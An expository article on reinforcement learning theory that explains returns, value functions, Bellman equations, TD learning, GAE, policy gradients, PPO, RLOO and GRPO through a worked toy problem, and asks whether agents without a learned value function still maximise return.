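# Value functions and returns in reinforcement learning, and what an agent optimises without them

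## What are returns, value functions and action-value functions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and it may depend more on what the program did twenty steps earlier than on its latest action. This number is the only feedback the program gets, whereas in supervised learning, another branch, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to train large language models.

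The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with less weight on later ones. The value function is a prediction of that sum. Training aims to increase the return, and the prediction is often a great help, but an agent can still be trained to increase the return without it. This is easy to miss because returns and value functions share most of their mathematics.

### Agents, states and rewards

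The standard model of the reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the field took from optimal control. An agent, the learner and decision maker, interacts with an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each discrete time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. It then receives a reward $r_t$, which is a single number, and enters a new state $s_{t+1}$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$.

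Formally, an MDP is a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets the weight of later rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses this long-standing definition.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward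 is −3. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so the action with the higher reward now may lead to a worse state later.

According to the same chapter, a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because otherwise it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The reward specifies what the designer wants. Hints about how to achieve it belong elsewhere, for instance in the initial policy or the initial value function.

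### The return

Write $G_t$ for the return from step $t$. Then

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1},$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. (Some texts, Sutton and Barto's among them, write $r_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows $a_t$. Nothing of substance hangs on it.) The second equality is worth a pause, since most of what follows depends on it: the return from now is the present reward plus a shrunken copy of the return from the next step.

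According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discount factor $\gamma$ serves two purposes. First, it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Second, it gives an agent a higher return for reaching a reward sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 adds about 0.86 to the return if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it, and about 0.84 if it takes 17. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also interprets $\gamma$ as a survival probability, as if the interaction had a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step.

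When a task falls into separate episodes, such as games or runs through a maze, the sum is finite even without discounting, so the designer can set $\gamma = 1$. One exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and that shows no improvement. This is probably because every policy that eventually escapes earns the same return of 1, however long it takes. With a discount factor below 1, or a reward of −1 for each step inside the maze, faster escapes would earn a higher return. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, although engineers often tune it as if it were a technical setting.

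The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the *expected* return, which is the return averaged over the randomness in both the environment and the policy.

### Values and advantages

Suppose the agent is in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from there on. The value function is the return it can expect:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s].$$

The action-value function fixes the first action as well, and lets the policy take over afterwards:

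$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a].$$

A state's value is the average of its action-values, each weighted by the probability that the policy picks that action. The difference between the two is the advantage, which *Smoothing Advantage Learning* (2022) writes in the usual way as

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

A positive advantage means the action has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state. The advantages in any state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

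A toy problem with two decisions illustrates all of this. The agent starts in state S. If it picks "take", it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. If it picks "wait", it receives 0 and moves to state M. In M it can pick "finish", for a reward of 3, or "quit", for a reward of 0, and both end the episode. Let $\gamma = 0.9$.

Suppose a policy picks each action with equal probability in both states. From M it receives a reward of 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, so $V(M) = 1.5$. Waiting in S gives no immediate reward and leads to M in one step, so $Q(S, \text{wait}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$. Taking has a value of 1, so the value of S is the average of the two, 1.175. The best policy always finishes in M, which raises $V(M)$ to 3 and the value of waiting to 2.7.

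| Quantity ($\gamma = 0.9$) | Random policy | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| $V(M)$ | 1.5 | 3 |
| $Q(S, \text{take})$ | 1 | 1 |
| $Q(S, \text{wait})$ | 1.35 | 2.7 |
| $V(S)$ | 1.175 | 2.7 |
| $A(S, \text{take})$ | −0.175 | −1.7 |
| $A(S, \text{wait})$ | 0.175 | 0 |

Under the best policy, waiting is worth $3\gamma$ and taking is worth 1, so waiting is better whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 1/3. If $\gamma$ is read as the probability of surviving to the next step, then at $\gamma = 1/3$ the agent has a one-in-three chance of living to collect the reward of 3, which is worth the same on average as a certain reward of 1.

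Under the random policy, waiting is worth only $1.5\gamma$, so it beats taking the 1 only if $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3. At $\gamma = 0.5$, an agent that chose by the random policy's action-values would take the 1, although the best plan is to wait and then finish. Those action-values are correct, but only for an agent that will choose at random in M. An action-value always depends on what the agent will do afterwards, so the values change as the policy improves.

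A state's value can also be lower than the immediate reward available there. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a five-by-five grid on which an agent moves at random, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of −1 for bumping into the edge. Every action in one special cell gives a reward of 10, but the cell's value is 8.8 because the agent then lands in a cell where it is likely to hit the edge. Every action in a second special cell gives a reward of 5, and that cell's value is 5.3 because the agent then lands in a cell with positive value. Under the best policy, the two special cells have values of 24.4 and 19.4, since the agent can keep returning to them for the rewards.

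### The Bellman equations

Combining the definition of $V$ with the recursion $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$ gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

In words, the value of a state is the average reward on the next step plus the discounted average value of the state it leads to. There is one such equation for each state, so $n$ states give $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, and $V^\pi$ is their only solution.

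For the best policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's choices:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

The action-value version is

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

The maximum makes these equations nonlinear, but in a finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1 they still have exactly one solution.

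Value functions remove the need to compare whole plans. An agent with two actions at each of 20 steps has more than a million possible action sequences. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, starts at the last step, where it finds the best action in every state and records what each state is then worth. Each earlier step needs only the values recorded for the step after it. With ten states, this takes 400 one-step evaluations (20 steps, ten states, two actions). *Time consistency of the mean-risk problem* (2018), a paper on portfolio choice, likewise describes replacing one complicated problem with a series of easier one-step problems, each of which takes the next period's value function as its input. In the toy problem, the agent solves M first and finds that finishing is worth 3. In S, it then only has to compare 1 with 0.9 × 3.

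An agent that knows $V^*$ can act optimally over the long run by looking one step ahead and picking the action with the highest reward plus discounted next value, because $V^*$ already accounts for later rewards. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can pick the action with the highest $Q^*$ value in its current state, without looking ahead or having a model of how the environment responds.

Hardly anyone solves these equations exactly, because doing so requires accurate knowledge of the environment's probabilities, a state that contains all the relevant information, and enough computing power. Backgammon meets the first two requirements but not the third. It has about $10^{20}$ states, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day. Working systems instead estimate values from experience, for example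 by averaging the returns that followed each state.

### What has to hold for a value function to work

One assumption behind the recursion is that the state contains everything about the past that bears on the future. This is the Markov property, which gives Markov decision processes their name. A robot that sees a door may be in any of several corridors, and the best move may differ from one to the next. If the camera image alone served as the state, its value would blend the values of these different situations. Murphy describes the usual solutions, in which the agent either treats its whole history of observations as the state or keeps a probability distribution over where it might be. The second is exact in principle but takes far too much computation for most sizeable problems.

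Rewards must also add up, and their weights must shrink by the same factor at each step, which is called exponential discounting. Without a constant factor, the best choice in S can depend on when the agent evaluates it. For example, suppose the toy problem had weights of 1 for a reward now, 0.3 for a reward one step away and 0.2 for a reward two steps away. One step before reaching S, the agent compares 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for waiting with 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for taking, and plans to wait. Once in S, it compares 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for waiting with 1 for taking, and takes. With a constant $\gamma$, an extra step of delay shrinks the value of both options by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

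*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) turns this into an axiom about preferences, "temporal γ-indifference". Let $A$ and $B$ be two possible futures and $t$ a transition that comes before either of them. If $u$ measures how good a future is, the axiom amounts to

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big],$$

so that putting the same step in front of both futures rescales the gap between them and does nothing else. (The discount may vary from one transition to another, which makes the result a little more general than the usual constant.) Add the four axioms by which von Neumann and Morgenstern characterised preferences that maximise expected utility, and there is a reward function on single transitions whose expected discounted sum reproduces the preferences.

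That result bears on the "reward hypothesis", the claim that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from the result that the hypothesis holds only for goals of a certain kind. A designer who believes that two outcomes cannot be ranked, or that they share no common scale, cannot express that belief in a reward function. This seems a fair objection to the hypothesis as a claim about all goals, but it has little effect on the mathematics of value functions, which applies wherever the axioms hold.

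The remaining assumption is that the agent is indifferent to risk. In the toy problem under the random policy, waiting gives a return of 2.7 or 0 with equal probability, while taking always gives 1. The value function is only the mean return, so waiting has the higher value, 1.35, even though a cautious decision maker might well prefer the certain 1.

How far could one relax this and keep the Bellman equation? Not very far, as Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved for problems of fixed length without discounting. Among continuous objectives, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only the expected return and the exponential utilities,

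$$U_\lambda = \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda G}\big],$$

which are cautious for negative $\lambda$, fond of risk for positive $\lambda$, and equal to the plain mean in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to 0. With $\lambda = -1$ and no discounting, an even chance of 3 or nothing is worth about 0.64, so an agent that expected to toss a coin in M would take the 1. Discounting rules out even this family in its simple form. One can still optimise an exponential utility by changing it at every step, but then the best action depends on the time as well as on the state.

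Part of the reason is that the best action in a state must not depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. Suppose an agent's designer cares only whether its total reaches 3, and the agent comes to a state where it can accept a certain 1 or toss a coin for 3 or nothing. If it arrives with 2, it should accept the 1, but if it arrives with nothing, it should toss the coin. No function of the state alone can rank the two actions, because the best one depends on the reward already collected. Investors who combine expected wealth and risk into a single score have a related problem. Their objective does not satisfy the Bellman equation, and the plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow.

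One way around this is to include the reward collected so far in the state, though Marthe and colleagues note that the resulting algorithms still take much more computation to run. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows that, with this larger state, a form of dynamic programming that tracks the whole distribution of returns can optimise the expected value of any function of the return, provided the problem has a fixed length and no discounting.

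## How does an agent estimate returns and learn from them?

An agent that can't solve the Bellman equations has to learn from the states, actions and rewards in its own episodes. It estimates how good its states and actions are, then uses these estimates to improve its behaviour.

### Waiting for the whole return

The simplest estimate of a state's value is the return that followed it. The agent plays the episode to the end, adds up the discounted rewards and moves its estimate part of the way towards the total:

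$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[G_t - V(s_t)\big],$$

where the step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. This is the Monte Carlo method.

An estimate can be wrong because of bias, the gap between its average over many episodes and the true value, or variance, how widely it scatters from one episode to the next. The Monte Carlo return has no bias, because a state's value is defined as the average return from it, but its variance can be large. In the toy problem, an agent that follows the random policy from S gets a return of 1 half the time, 2.7 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time. The average is the correct 1.175, but the standard deviation is 0.97, so an average over 100 episodes will typically miss by about 0.1. The variance tends to be larger in longer episodes, because every random event up to the end adds to it.

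### Updating from the next estimate

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait for the end of the episode. After one step the agent knows the reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$, and it already has an estimate of what that state is worth. It can compare its old estimate with the sum of the two:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

This difference is the one-step TD error $\delta_t$, and the update is $V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

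*Temporal-Difference Learning*, the sixth chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, illustrates the difference with a drive home from work. The driver expects a 30-minute trip when leaving the office. Rain at the car raises the forecast to 40 minutes in total, a clear highway lowers it to 35, a slow truck raises it to 40 again, and the trip ends up taking 43. The Monte Carlo error in the first forecast is 13 minutes, and the driver learns it only on arriving home. The TD errors are the changes from each forecast to the next: +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0. They also add up to 13. In general, as long as the estimates stay fixed during the episode,

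$$G_t - V(s_t) = \delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \gamma^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

so a Monte Carlo error is a discounted sum of TD errors.

A driver using TD learning can therefore raise the estimated travel time from the office while still stuck in a traffic jam. TD learning also reuses old knowledge. If the driver moves to a new office but joins the highway at the same place, the highway estimates are still good, and a single trip is enough to base an estimate for the new car park on them.

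The TD target has low variance because it contains only one random step, but it is biased whenever $V(s_{t+1})$ is wrong. Suppose all estimates in the toy problem start at 0, and in the first episode the agent waits and then finishes. The target for S is 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the estimate for S stays at 0 even though the episode ended with a reward of 3. The estimate for M rises, and the update on a later visit to S uses the new value. A Monte Carlo update would have moved the estimate for S towards 2.7 after the first episode.

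### Mixing the two: the λ-return and GAE

Between these extremes, an agent can use the first few observed rewards and bootstrap after that. In the episode "wait, finish", with the random policy's values as estimates, the one-step target for S is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The two-step target is the full return, 2.7. The λ-return is a weighted average of all such targets. The one-step target has weight $1-\lambda$, each longer target has $\lambda$ times the weight of the one before it, and the full return has the remaining weight. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the λ-return from S is 0.05 × 1.35 + 0.95 × 2.7, or about 2.63.

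Subtracting $V(s_t)$ from the λ-return gives an estimate of the advantage of the action the agent took. The weights then collapse into a short formula, the generalised advantage estimator (GAE):

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) analysed this estimator and used it to train simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimator is the one-step TD error, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the observed return minus the state's estimated value.

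For "wait, finish", the two errors are

$$\delta_0 = 0 + 0.9 \times 1.5 - 1.175 = 0.175, \qquad \delta_1 = 3 - 1.5 = 1.5.$$

The estimated advantage of waiting is therefore 0.175 at $\lambda = 0$, about 1.46 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 1.525 at $\lambda = 1$. The true advantage is 0.175. The two larger estimates are too high because the agent happened to finish in this episode, and they are too low in an episode where it quits.

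| $\lambda$ | Agent waits, then finishes | Agent waits, then quits | Average with correct values | Average if the estimate for M is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | −0.725 |
| 0.95 | 1.46 | −1.11 | 0.175 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.525 | −1.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

With correct values, every setting of $\lambda$ gives the right average, and $\lambda = 0$ gives it with no variance. The last column uses an estimate of 0.5 for M, where the true value is 1.5. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent would then estimate that waiting is much worse than average, and more episodes would not correct this while the estimate for M stayed wrong. Schulman and colleagues call bias more pernicious than variance because more data reduces variance but not bias.

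They also use the discount factor to reduce variance. They wanted their robots to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards, but a $\gamma$ below 1 reduced the noise by shrinking the contribution of distant rewards. This biases the update even when the value estimates are perfect, whereas a $\lambda$ below 1 biases it only when they are inaccurate. In the toy problem, an agent that computed the random policy's advantages with $\gamma = 0.5$ would learn to take the 1, although waiting has the higher undiscounted return.

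The robots did best with a $\lambda$ well below the best $\gamma$. In *Back to Basics*, however, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on human preferences with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward was higher at each increase. They argue that a pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible continuations, so variance is low and there is little to gain by accepting bias. This seems plausible, and it means that a $\lambda$ that works well for one kind of task may not suit another.

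### Acting on the values: Q-learning

Once an agent has estimates, the most direct way to use them is to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning does this with action-values. After each step it applies the update

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

which is a TD update built on the Bellman equation for the best policy. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from an occasional random action so that it keeps trying the alternatives.

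Suppose all the estimates in the toy problem start at 0 and $\alpha = 1$. The first time the agent waits and finishes, its estimate for finishing in M becomes 3. The second time, its estimate for waiting in S becomes 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is the correct value under the best policy. Because the target uses the maximum estimate in M, this update doesn't depend on what the agent does there next. An agent that chose at random would still learn the value 2.7, whereas averaging the returns of the same episodes would give 1.35. Learning about one policy from the behaviour of another is called off-policy learning, and it lets an agent learn from old data or from someone else's.

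Q-learning is less reliable when a neural network or another approximation replaces the table of estimates. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) point out that an arbitrarily small change in one estimate can switch the agent to a different action. They cite earlier results in which Q-learning failed to settle on any policy, even in simple problems with simple approximations. Always picking the action with the highest estimate also makes the policy deterministic, but an agent that can't see the full state may do better by randomising. The highest estimate is also hard to compute when actions are continuous, such as the torque in a robot's joint.

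### The policy gradient theorem and REINFORCE

An agent can instead represent the policy itself as a function with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and change them along the policy gradient, the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$.

At first sight it looks very hard to compute. A change of policy affects which actions the agent takes in each state, but it also affects which states the agent reaches, and that depends on an environment the agent doesn't know. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues proved for any MDP, removes the difficulty:

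$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s)\; Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ is the sum, over all steps $t$, of $\gamma^t$ times the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $t$. The formula contains no derivative of $d^\pi$, so the agent doesn't need to know how changing the policy affects which states it visits.

The proof starts by writing a state's value as the average of its action-values. Differentiating that average gives two terms, one for the change in the action probabilities and one for the change in the action-values. The action-values change only through the value of the next state, so the second term contains the derivative of that next value, discounted by one step. Repeating the argument at every later step leaves a sum of terms of the first kind.

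We can check the theorem on the toy problem. Let $p$ be the probability of waiting in S and $q$ the probability of finishing in M. The expected return is $J = (1-p) + 2.7pq$. At $p = q = 0.5$, differentiating $J$ with respect to $p$ gives −1 + 2.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The theorem gives the same number, because the action-values of waiting and taking differ by 1.35 − 1 = 0.35. A higher $p$ also brings the agent to M more often, but $Q(S, \text{wait})$ already includes the expected return from M.

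To estimate the gradient from experience, one uses the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which turns the sum over actions into an average over the actions the agent actually takes. The remaining unknown is $Q^\pi$. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, puts the observed return in its place:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t).$$

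REINFORCE learns without a value function. It makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, and on average its update points along the policy gradient. Many implementations leave out the factor $\gamma^t$ from the update.

It is noisy, though. Suppose a single parameter sets the agent's preference for waiting in S, with $\pi(\text{wait}) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ the agent waits half the time, and the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 if it waits and −0.5 if it takes. The following table gives the gradient estimate from each possible episode, computed with the plain return, the return minus $V(S)$, and the one-step TD error.

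| Episode | Probability | Plain return | Return minus $V(S)$ | One-step TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1/2 | −0.5 | 0.0875 | 0.0875 |
| Wait, finish | 1/4 | 1.35 | 0.7625 | 0.0875 |
| Wait, quit | 1/4 | 0 | −0.5875 | 0.0875 |
| Average | | 0.0875 | 0.0875 | 0.0875 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0 |

With plain returns, half of all episodes push the agent towards taking, the worse action, because taking earns a positive reward. The update favours the better action only when averaged over many episodes. Subtracting the value of the state reduces the noise by more than a third and leaves the average update unchanged, because the subtracted amount doesn't depend on the action. A quantity subtracted for this purpose is called a baseline. Using the TD error removes the noise completely here, but only because the values are exact and the environment isn't random.

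### Actor-critic methods and PPO

In practice an agent has to learn $V$ as well. An actor-critic method trains both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of its value function (the critic). The critic learns from returns or TD errors, and the actor follows the policy gradient with an advantage estimate such as GAE in place of $Q^\pi$. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic provides only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. When $\lambda < 1$, its estimates also stand in for later rewards, so its errors can move the policy in the wrong direction.

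Sutton and colleagues proved that an approximate critic can still give the exact policy gradient if it has converged to the best fit of the action-values and its form matches the policy's, which in effect makes it a linear function of certain features of the policy. Critics built from neural networks generally don't have this form, so the guarantee is of limited use for most current systems.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the best-known method of this kind. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several update steps on each batch of data, because collecting fresh episodes is expensive. With the plain policy gradient this often changes the policy far too much. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between an action's new and old probability, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)$, and maximises the average of

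$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where "clip" means that a ratio outside the given range counts as the nearest end of the range. Take an action with an old probability of 0.5 and let $\epsilon = 0.2$. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.6. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops rewarding further decreases at 0.4. When the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the full penalty in place.

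In each round of PPO, several copies of the agent act for a fixed number of steps, usually far fewer than a whole episode. The algorithm computes GAE for every step, using the critic's estimate for the return beyond the last step collected. It makes several passes over the data to improve the clipped objective and reduce the critic's squared error. Then it discards the data and starts again with the new policy.

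On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without clipping, the same algorithm averaged −0.39, mostly because it did far worse than random on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 when the measure was reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learning. On the last 100 episodes, ACER, a rival actor-critic method, won 28 games to PPO's 19.

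### Comparing answers within a group

In 2000, Sutton and colleagues wrote that REINFORCE learned much more slowly than methods with value functions and had attracted little attention. It has since come back into use for training language models. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually receives a single reward when the answer is complete. A critic for PPO has to predict that reward from every unfinished answer. Critic-free methods instead sample several answers to the same prompt and compare their rewards.

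REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues tested on language models, treats a whole answer as one action. With $K$ answers and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving an answer's own reward out of the average used as its baseline makes the baseline independent of that answer, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

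Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems, uses the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}.$$

It uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective and adds a penalty if the policy drifts too far from a reference model. Ahmadian and colleagues included a similar penalty in the reward when they used RLOO.

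Suppose a model gives four answers to a question and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Advantage | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | 1 | −1/3 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 from each reward gives the first row. For RLOO, in the second row, the baseline is 0 for the right answer and 1/3 for each wrong one. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) note in *Le Critique* that the first row is always $(K-1)/K$ times the second, which is three quarters here. Including an answer's own reward in its baseline therefore introduces a bias, but this only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, much as a smaller step size would.

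*Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size, which gives the four rewards a standard deviation of 0.433. Dividing by one less than the group size, the usual small-sample correction, would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5 instead. Dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the update within one question, but it changes how much weight that question gets relative to others.

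A group's average reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value under the current policy. Both methods compute this estimate afresh for each prompt and then discard it, so they don't need to train a second model or keep one in memory. However, they must sample several answers per prompt, and the estimate covers only the starting state, whereas a critic can also estimate the value partway through an answer, such as after a promising first step or an obvious mistake.

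For this reason, standard GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. If the right answer above contains a wasted paragraph, each token in it gets the same advantage of 1.73 as the tokens of the decisive step. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a variant in which a separate model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point on, so the advantage can change within an answer. This variant did better than standard GRPO on the two benchmarks used to compare them, but it needs a model that can score individual steps.

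## Does an agent without a value function still maximise return?

REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO all train a policy without a learned value function. Whether an agent still maximises return depends on which component its designer removes, and four different removals are easy to confuse.

| What the designer removes | How the agent then learns | Result in the toy problem |
|---|---|---|
| The learned value function | From observed returns | It learns to wait and finish |
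| Future rewards in the update | From each action's immediate reward | It learns to take the 1 |
| Maximisation | By predicting which actions lead to which returns | It can aim for any return, including 0 |
| The task reward | From another reward, such as one for novelty | It goes wherever the new reward is highest |

Removing the learned value function does not change the training objective, which is the expected return $J(\theta)$. This return depends only on the policy, the environment and the rewards. In the toy problem it is $(1-p) + 2.7pq$, where $p$ is the probability of waiting in S and $q$ the probability of finishing in M. A critic's parameters do not appear in this formula. The policy and the environment also determine the value of each state, so M is worth 1.5 under the random policy whether or not the agent estimates it.

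### Why a baseline leaves the average update alone

The update could still differ, since an actor-critic method subtracts the critic's estimate from the return and REINFORCE doesn't. Let $b(s)$ be any baseline that doesn't depend on the action. Its average contribution to the gradient in state $s$ is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

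The first step uses the identity $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi$. The rest follows because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so any change in the policy that makes one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total. REINFORCE therefore performs gradient ascent on the same expected return with or without a baseline.

The proof holds even if the baseline is inaccurate. In the toy problem, a baseline of 1,000 in S gives the same average gradient as the correct value of 1.175, but with far more noise. With the correct value, the agent needs about 30 episodes before the standard error of its gradient estimate is as small as the gradient. With no baseline it needs about 75, and with a baseline of 1,000 it needs more than 30 million. A bad baseline can therefore make learning impractically slow without changing the agent's objective.

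The baseline must not depend on the action. If the agent subtracted the exact action-value, 1.35 after waiting and 1 after taking, the updates in S would average to zero and the agent would never learn that waiting is better.

"Maximise" here means that training pushes expected return upwards. Following the gradient doesn't guarantee the best policy, with or without a critic. For example, if an agent initially finishes in M less than 37% of the time, waiting gives it a lower average return than taking the 1. It therefore first learns to take the 1, then seldom visits M and learns only slowly to finish there.

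### Are policy-gradient methods "value-free"?

Psychologists and neuroscientists also disagree about whether people and animals choose by comparing learned values. Most models assume that they do. In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) propose policy-gradient models, which do not learn action-values, as an alternative. They argue that these models explain several behavioural and neural findings more simply.

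*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) gives an example of what such a model leaves out. Four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, which is an optimal policy because it always earns 3 drops. But the weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. A critic wouldn't supply this information either, because in the usual actor-critic model it learns the values of states, not actions.

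Hayden and Niv also describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015). People learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the less rewarding option from the first pair and the less punishing option from the second, they tended to pick the less punishing one. This would be a poor choice if they were comparing expected outcomes on a single scale, but it makes sense if they had learned a preference within each pair. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* provides further evidence from nine mice that learned to collect a reward after a cue. A policy-learning model related to REINFORCE fitted their behaviour better than a value-learning model with the same number of free parameters.

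Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, accept many of the criticisms of value-based models but deny that policy-gradient methods are value-free, because a policy-gradient agent needs values to learn even though it doesn't consult them when it acts. In REINFORCE, the observed return is a single-sample estimate of $Q^\pi(s,a)$, and the agent discards this estimate after using it for one update. Fox and Loewenstein call this a "volatile" representation of value.

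They make the same point in reverse about Q-learning, which stores values but no separate policy. It still has a policy, because it derives one from the values whenever it acts. Both kinds of agent have to evaluate and improve their behaviour, but Q-learning stores the values, while an agent without a value function stores the policy.

The idea that a policy-gradient agent learns from rewards alone may come partly from experiments with bandit problems, in which each choice earns a reward and has no effect on later choices. In these problems, the return is the same as the immediate reward. In longer problems, replacing the return with the immediate reward generally leads to a worse policy.

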